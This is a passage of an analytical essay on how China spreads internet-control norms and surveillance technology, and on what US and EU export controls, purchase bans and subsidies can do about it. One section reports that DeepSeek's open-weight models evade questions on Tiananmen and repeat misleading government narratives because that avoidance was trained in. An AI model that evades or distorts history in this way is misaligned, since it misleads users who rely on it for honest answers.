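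The main forum of the second kind is the World Internet Conference, which China has held in Wuzhen since 2014. At the first one, the organisers pushed a draft declaration under delegates' hotel doors late at night, asking them to endorse respect for internet sovereignty. Some delegates objected, and the conference closed without adopting it. In 2017 China got signatures in Wuzhen for a different document. Thibaut (2026), in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road*, reports that Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Turkey, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates joined China in an initiative on the digital economy. The agreement covered cooperation on business and infrastructure and did not change how anyone runs the internet.

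Technical standards could have a more lasting effect. A standard is an agreed specification that lets equipment from different makers work together, and a country that buys equipment built to it also gets whatever controls the design allows. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed "New IP", a new set of basic rules for sending data across networks, at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. Huawei argued that future uses such as remote surgery would need these rules. Critics feared the design would make it easier for states to track users and cut them off. Russia was sympathetic, but European governments and the United States opposed the plan, and the ITU did not take it up. Chinese companies have also submitted draft standards on face recognition and video surveillance to the ITU. Such drafts attract less attention, and poorer countries without their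 own standards bodies may be more inclined to adopt the resulting standards.

The UN cybercrime convention went furthest, but Russia led that effort. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin drafting a treaty. China, Cambodia, Egypt and Iran were among the co-sponsors of Russia's resolution. During the negotiations China wanted the treaty to make spreading false information online a crime. The final text, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024, leaves this out and deals mostly with offences such as hacking, online fraud and child abuse material.

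The danger in the treaty is that it obliges states to help each other collect electronic evidence for any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish criticism that severely. A state may refuse if it believes the request is meant to punish someone for political opinions, so a critic's protection depends largely on which state receives the request. The European Union, Britain, China and Russia signed the treaty at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

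China has had some success in establishing the principle that governments should make the rules for the internet, but much less in getting its own rules adopted. This supports Strittmatter's account of Beijing's aims more than it supports any claim that Beijing has achieved them.

### Geneva and Brussels

His claim about the UN Human Rights Council has held up well. In June 2017 China sponsored a resolution on how development contributes to human rights, and the Council passed it by 30 votes to 13. Western governments objected that it seemed to make rights depend on economic progress. In October 2022 the Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang, which was the result Beijing wanted. Pakistan, Indonesia and Senegal were among those that voted with China. Their reasons surely differed, and some governments dislike any resolution against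 an individual country.

China has also tried to influence who does the Council's work. Inboden and Anouk Wear describe how China places its nationals on UN human rights bodies and directs money to mandates it agrees with, according to the Strauss Center's summary of their September 2026 article.

Less visible help comes from friendly organisations. When the Council reviewed Vietnam's record in 2019, many states criticised the country's new cybersecurity law. Most of the organisations based in Vietnam and China, including the China Society for Human Rights Studies, praised Vietnam's record and, Nguyen and colleagues note, did not mention the law.

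Later events have given less support to Strittmatter's remark, which The China Project quotes, that Hungary and Greece had practically given China a seat in Brussels. He had grounds for it, since EU statements on foreign policy need every member's consent and Greece blocked one on China's human rights record in 2017. Hungary blocked another on Hong Kong in 2021. But in March of that year all the members, including Greece and Hungary, agreed to sanction Chinese officials over Xinjiang.

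The "17+1" shrank to fourteen European countries after Lithuania left in 2021 and Estonia and Latvia left in 2022. Many members had received less Chinese investment than they hoped for, and China's closeness to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine made the group harder to defend in the Baltic states. China still has ties to individual governments. Greece and Hungary are two of only five countries that Zhuang and colleagues list as having signed their first bilateral police agreement with China since April 2022.

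### Control that governments wanted anyway

Many governments want control of their own networks for reasons that have nothing to do with China. By 2018 Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan all required companies to store certain data locally. India, China's rival, proposed to do the same on privacy grounds. Governments worry about foreign spying and about American companies that ignore their courts, and some want to silence critics. On this view, Strittmatter wrongly attributes a worldwide trend to Chinese influence.

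Thailand fits the objection quite well. Its military seized power in 2014, and ARTICLE 19 accepts that the country's turn away from democracy began before the Digital Silk Road, but argues that cooperation with China then supplied "tools and templates" for repression. In Cambodia, where China is involved in nearly every part of the digital system, the government has been working since 2021 on a National Internet Gateway modelled on China's Great Firewall, which filters foreign websites. ARTICLE 19 relied on press reports and local experts, and chose its four countries because China was active there, so it cannot say how far similar governments got without Chinese help.

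Vietnam's case partly answers this objection. The Vietnamese government has a strict law and clearly wants to control what people say online. But Bui and Lee point out that it has no Great Firewall and no domestic substitutes for Google, Facebook or YouTube, so it has to tolerate more freedom than China does. Outside help can matter a great deal to a government that wants control but lacks the means. This also fits Carter and Carter's finding that autocracies censored more after they received Huawei's equipment. The objection is right about where the demand for control comes from, but China can still make that demand much easier to satisfy.

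### Chinese AI abroad

Since 2023 the Digital Silk Road has moved from cables and networks towards AI services, training and standards. Thibaut describes how Chinese companies bundle these into a "tech stack" of compatible networks, data centres and applications. Once a government has bought one layer, it is easier to buy the next from China and more expensive to switch to another supplier. Huawei had built around 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks by 2021, so the first layer is often already in place. Companies also offer "AI-in-a-box" for places with little computing power and services in local languages. They sell cyber sovereignty too, in the form of data centres that keep a country's data at home.

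Beijing sets broad priorities, but the companies choose and run most of the projects. They sometimes add the Digital Silk Road label to a deal they have already made. Thibaut counts Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, the two countries Strittmatter named in 2019, among the states aligned with China on AI governance. China wins this support largely by talking about development and training. She also finds weaknesses in its approach, including opaque loans, distrust of Chinese surveillance exports and a growing fear of dependence. Governments that want Chinese AI may therefore not want to copy how China governs.

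Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese rules require public AI services to avoid politically forbidden content. Developers can comply by filtering what a finished service displays or by training the model itself to avoid a subject. Someone abroad who downloads the model does not get the service's filter, but any avoidance trained into the model remains.

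In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre works for a rival government, but users in many countries have seen the models evade questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Retraining can undo this, at least in part. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer such questions. A ministry or school that uses the original model without retraining it gets the Chinese government's version of Chinese history, probably unintentionally.

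This differs from the export that worried Strittmatter. A model trained to avoid discussing Tiananmen protects the Chinese Communist Party's reputation, but it doesn't stop a Ugandan from asking about Uganda's president. A government that wanted to censor questions about its own leaders would have to add that censorship itself, and it could try to do so with an open-weight model from any country.

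## What export controls can and cannot stop

In October 2019 the US government put 28 Chinese police bodies and companies on a trade blacklist for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Strittmatter told getAbstract that a reaction to the camps there was "overdue". He doubted the motives of Donald Trump, who was "not known as a human rights activist" and might use such measures only to bargain in a trade war, but no other state had taken any practical step.

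He also thought the sanctions did not go far enough. In his view, the managers who equipped the camps had no real choice because Chinese companies do what the Party wants. Consistent sanctions would therefore also target the people responsible in the central government and larger companies. He gave the example of Huawei, which a senior police official welcomed as a "new soldier" in the fight for a peaceful region when it opened its Xinjiang site. The Huawei manager who thanked the official was also in charge of Western Europe.

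Strittmatter was wrong to think that Huawei was not yet on the blacklist; a legal notice on Mondaq at the time listed it as already included. The United States had added the company in May 2019 over alleged dealings with Iran, so he was right only that it had not been punished for Xinjiang. In July 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned Chen Quanguo, Party secretary of Xinjiang and a member of the Politburo.

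### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the blacklist, called the Entity List. Companies need a licence to sell US-controlled technology to the foreign organisations on it. To add an organisation, a committee of officials from several departments must have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

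BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 28 Chinese entities because of what they had done in Xinjiang. They are the Xinjiang regional police, 18 local police bureaus, Xinjiang Police College and eight companies. The companies include the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition companies Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, and iFlytek. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* quotes the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, who wanted to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations".

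Since then, anyone selling these organisations an item subject to US export rules has needed a licence. The rules cover American goods anywhere in the world and some foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. BIS normally refuses licence applications, but it considers a few items case by case, mostly equipment for detecting explosives or protecting people from chemical and biological agents.

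These rules limit what the 28 listed entities can buy. They do not stop Hikvision from selling cameras to Lagos or Karachi unless the cameras contain enough controlled American technology. Xinjiang Police College was already on the list when it taught Pakistani officers about counter-terrorism in 2024, but the training required no American parts.

### Chips, parts and foreign sales

A listing can still affect foreign sales indirectly. A face-recognition system needs processors in the cameras, servers to compare faces and disks to store the pictures. A manufacturer that loses an American part has to redesign the system, pay more for a substitute or sell a worse product, and a foreign customer may then choose another supplier. In 2020 the United States stopped foreign factories that use American technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence. Huawei's chip subsidiary supplied other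 Chinese camera makers, so the rule affected them too.

The camera makers looked for other suppliers. Dahua Technology (2021) told its shareholders that it had developed backup solutions and diversified its sources. A company has an incentive to reassure its investors, so sales figures are better evidence.

Hikvision (2020) reported overseas revenue of 16.24 billion yuan for 2019, most of which it earned before the October listing. For 2025, Hikvision (2026) reported 27.22 billion, an increase of 68 percent. The later figure counts only "main business" revenue, so the comparison may understate the growth. Overseas sales also rose from 28 to 29 percent of the company's revenue.

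Despite the listing, Hikvision's foreign sales grew by about 9 percent a year on average after 2019, compared with 14 percent in 2019. The listing may have slowed that growth, but the pandemic and other countries' restrictions could also explain the slowdown. The totals include cameras for shops and homes, so they don't show whether Hikvision sold more or less to foreign police.

Losing American customers was not much of a threat to Hikvision either. *Hikvision Admits USA Sales Falling*, an article in the trade publication IPVM from before the company was blacklisted over Xinjiang, put the United States at about 5 percent of Hikvision's revenue and judged that the company could afford to lose it. In its 2024 annual report, Hikvision (2025) complained of "standing, severe repression in some foreign countries" and promised to expand the overseas share of its revenue.

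Financial sanctions can do more than export controls. Sanctions on the contractor CEIEC disrupted Ecuador's existing camera network, which the Entity List could not have done directly, but they did not stop Ecuadorian municipalities from buying Chinese technology.

### The other instruments

None of the other government responses in the table directly bans Chinese companies from selling surveillance equipment to third countries.

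| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sellers of US-controlled technology | Nearly everything a listed organisation might buy | Extension to subsidiaries suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US chip controls | Sellers of US-controlled chips | Chips for training and running advanced AI | Some sales to China allowed; new rule on remote access |
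| EU dual-use regulation | Exporters in the EU | Listed goods, and other covert surveillance tools if meant for repression | In force and under evaluation |
| Purchase bans | Buyers or importers in the country that adopts them | Equipment from certain suppliers | In force in the United States and several other countries |
| Subsidised alternatives | Only those who accept the money | Loans and packages of non-Chinese technology | American and European programmes exist, but policing is not their focus |

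The suspended rule would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Without it, a listed company's subsidiary can often still buy what its parent cannot. BIS issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links to the truce between the two countries. China also prolonged the suspension of its own controls by two months under an agreement reached in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Strittmatter was right to fear that such measures would become bargaining chips.

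The chip controls have also become part of the bargaining between the United States and China. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that after a 2025 summit with Xi, Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to approved customers. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed export applications case by case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head pressed his staff to approve them faster.

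By November Beijing seemed to be the bigger obstacle. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and had withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving around 600,000 H200 chips in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

Chinese companies could also rent such chips in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to close this route, and it took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and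 Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China.

Export controls on advanced chips could hinder Chinese companies that want to run large AI services from data centres in Southeast Asia. They will probably matter much less for "safe city" surveillance systems, because a control room that matches faces from one city's cameras needs far fewer than 760 Nvidia H200s and can use older or Chinese chips.

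The push for EU rules began when journalists and researchers revealed between 2009 and 2011 that European companies had supplied surveillance technology to Bahrain, Egypt, Iran and Syria, as Brian Kot recounts in an essay in Feldstein, Alimardani and colleagues (2023), *New Digital Dilemmas*. The EU adopted a new regulation in 2021, after member states had weakened some of the proposed human rights protections. An exporter that learns that a surveillance tool is meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations must tell the national authorities, even if the tool is not on the EU's control list. The authorities then decide whether the sale needs a licence. The regulation defines these tools as designed for covert surveillance, which fits spyware better than openly visible street cameras.

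Halim's *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA* (2026) argues that weak EU controls still leave the trade in surveillance technology largely unchecked. The European Commission is reviewing how the regulation has worked and has asked for public comments in its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. It has also extended the control list, but the September additions concern areas such as chipmaking and advanced computing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

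Purchase bans restrict customers, such as US federal agencies, which since August 2019 have not been allowed to buy surveillance cameras from Hikvision or Dahua or telecoms equipment from Huawei. In 2022 the American communications regulator also stopped approving new equipment from these companies. The EU may follow with its own measures, and Euronews' *Commission to tighten EU market access as interference concerns rise* (2026) reported on such plans in July. These bans mainly defend against Chinese spying. They don't protect a Ugandan dissident, whose government wants the equipment and has no reason to ban it.

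Subsidised alternatives at least address the reasons poorer governments buy from China. A rival loan might have changed Ecuador's choice. In 2021 the US government's development lender offered up to $500 million to a telecoms consortium in Ethiopia, on condition that it did not spend the money on Huawei or ZTE equipment. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote complete American AI packages abroad, with help from federal lenders. But replacing the supplier doesn't necessarily reduce surveillance. Police can track the opposition with American cameras too, unless the lender sets conditions on their use and enforces them.

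### Should the rules single out China?

CNAS's *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China’s Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), testimony by a researcher at a Washington think tank to a US congressional commission, argues for a joint response to China. The witness considered the spread of Chinese-style laws and norms even more troubling than the spread of equipment. He wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law and spend more on technical standards, and he wanted a new group of technology-leading democracies to shape the rules. His main recommendations did not include new export controls, which makes sense because licence requirements cannot stop a government from copying Chinese laws.

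Feldstein (2020), in *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge*, objects that China is only one supplier among several. Companies from Israel, France, Britain, the United States and Russia also equip repressive governments. Huawei was working on safe cities in Saudi Arabia, but the Saudis bought mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE and face-recognition cameras from Japan's NEC. China was a minor exporter of hacking tools. Feldstein cites a 2016 survey of 528 surveillance companies, three quarters of which had their headquarters in NATO countries. He wants restrictions that cover suppliers in democracies as well as in China, with penalties for companies that knowingly sell harmful products to repressive regimes.

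China built its own system partly with help from foreign suppliers. The Lowy Institute's *Digital authoritarianism not just a China problem* describes the first security trade show held by China's Ministry of Public Security, which attracted exhibitors from 16 countries. The Canadian company Nortel sold technology that helped the Chinese police intercept telephone calls and filter the internet. Export controls would probably have achieved more then, when China had fewer suppliers of its own.

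Feldstein's own figures are good evidence against his argument. Chinese companies appeared to be the main suppliers of AI surveillance in 24 countries, and he accepts that many of these countries could not have obtained advanced systems without China's help. Strict rules for Israeli and French companies would not reduce those sales, and might increase them if a customer refused by a French company turned to a Chinese one. CSIS's *Export Controls and Human Rights* also notes that joint controls on advanced items could prevent misuse only if no foreign supplier fills the gap.

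Even so, Feldstein has the better argument about export controls. A government can license its own exporters, but it has no comparable power over Huawei. The group of democracies proposed in the CNAS testimony would include Israel, France, Britain and the United States, which are all on Feldstein's list of suppliers, so they could begin with their own companies. Some of this has happened with spyware. The United States put the Israeli company NSO Group on the Entity List in 2021, and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, advises governments that support a voluntary code on commercial hacking tools.

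Kot finds that both human rights and economic rivalry motivate US and EU export controls, although the usual view is that the United States uses them to stay ahead of its competitors and the EU uses them to protect rights. Between October 2019 and March 2023, BIS listed 74 Chinese companies and government bodies over Xinjiang. In March 2023 it confirmed that protecting human rights anywhere in the world was a reason to list an organisation, so it could now list a company for equipping foreign police. But the chip controls of 2022 applied whether or not the buyer had anything to do with repression, and Kot thinks their main aim was to hold back China's technology. When the Dutch government restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, it named Dutch technological leadership as one of its goals.

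The reasons governments give for export controls are not always a reliable guide to their motives. The law firm Akin Gump explained in 2022 that, outside international control agreements and arms embargoes, EU law basically allowed new controls only for public security or human rights. A European government that wanted to protect an industry would therefore have had reason to cite human rights.

One could reply to Kot that if a police force can't get a chip, it makes no difference to the people under surveillance whether the United States was concerned about Uyghurs or Nvidia's competitors. But motives do affect how long a control lasts. A government that restricts chips to gain an advantage may allow their sale again when it gets a better offer, as the United States did with the H200.

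Strittmatter's main contribution to this debate is his reporting on Megvii, SenseTime and iFlytek. It came out before BIS listed all three, but no available source shows that it influenced the decision. If Chinese companies cannot refuse the Party, as his account suggests, the threat of sanctions will not persuade them to stop working for the police in Xinjiang. A listing can only deprive them of parts until they find other suppliers.

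He proposes less on exports. The sanctions he called overdue were a response to Xinjiang, and in the same interview he described Huawei's sales to mayors without suggesting how to prevent them. He also did not discuss what Western governments should do about their own companies that sell to autocrats. If Huawei withdrew its offer, the mayor of Karachi would still have an election to win and could ask a French or American company for cameras.
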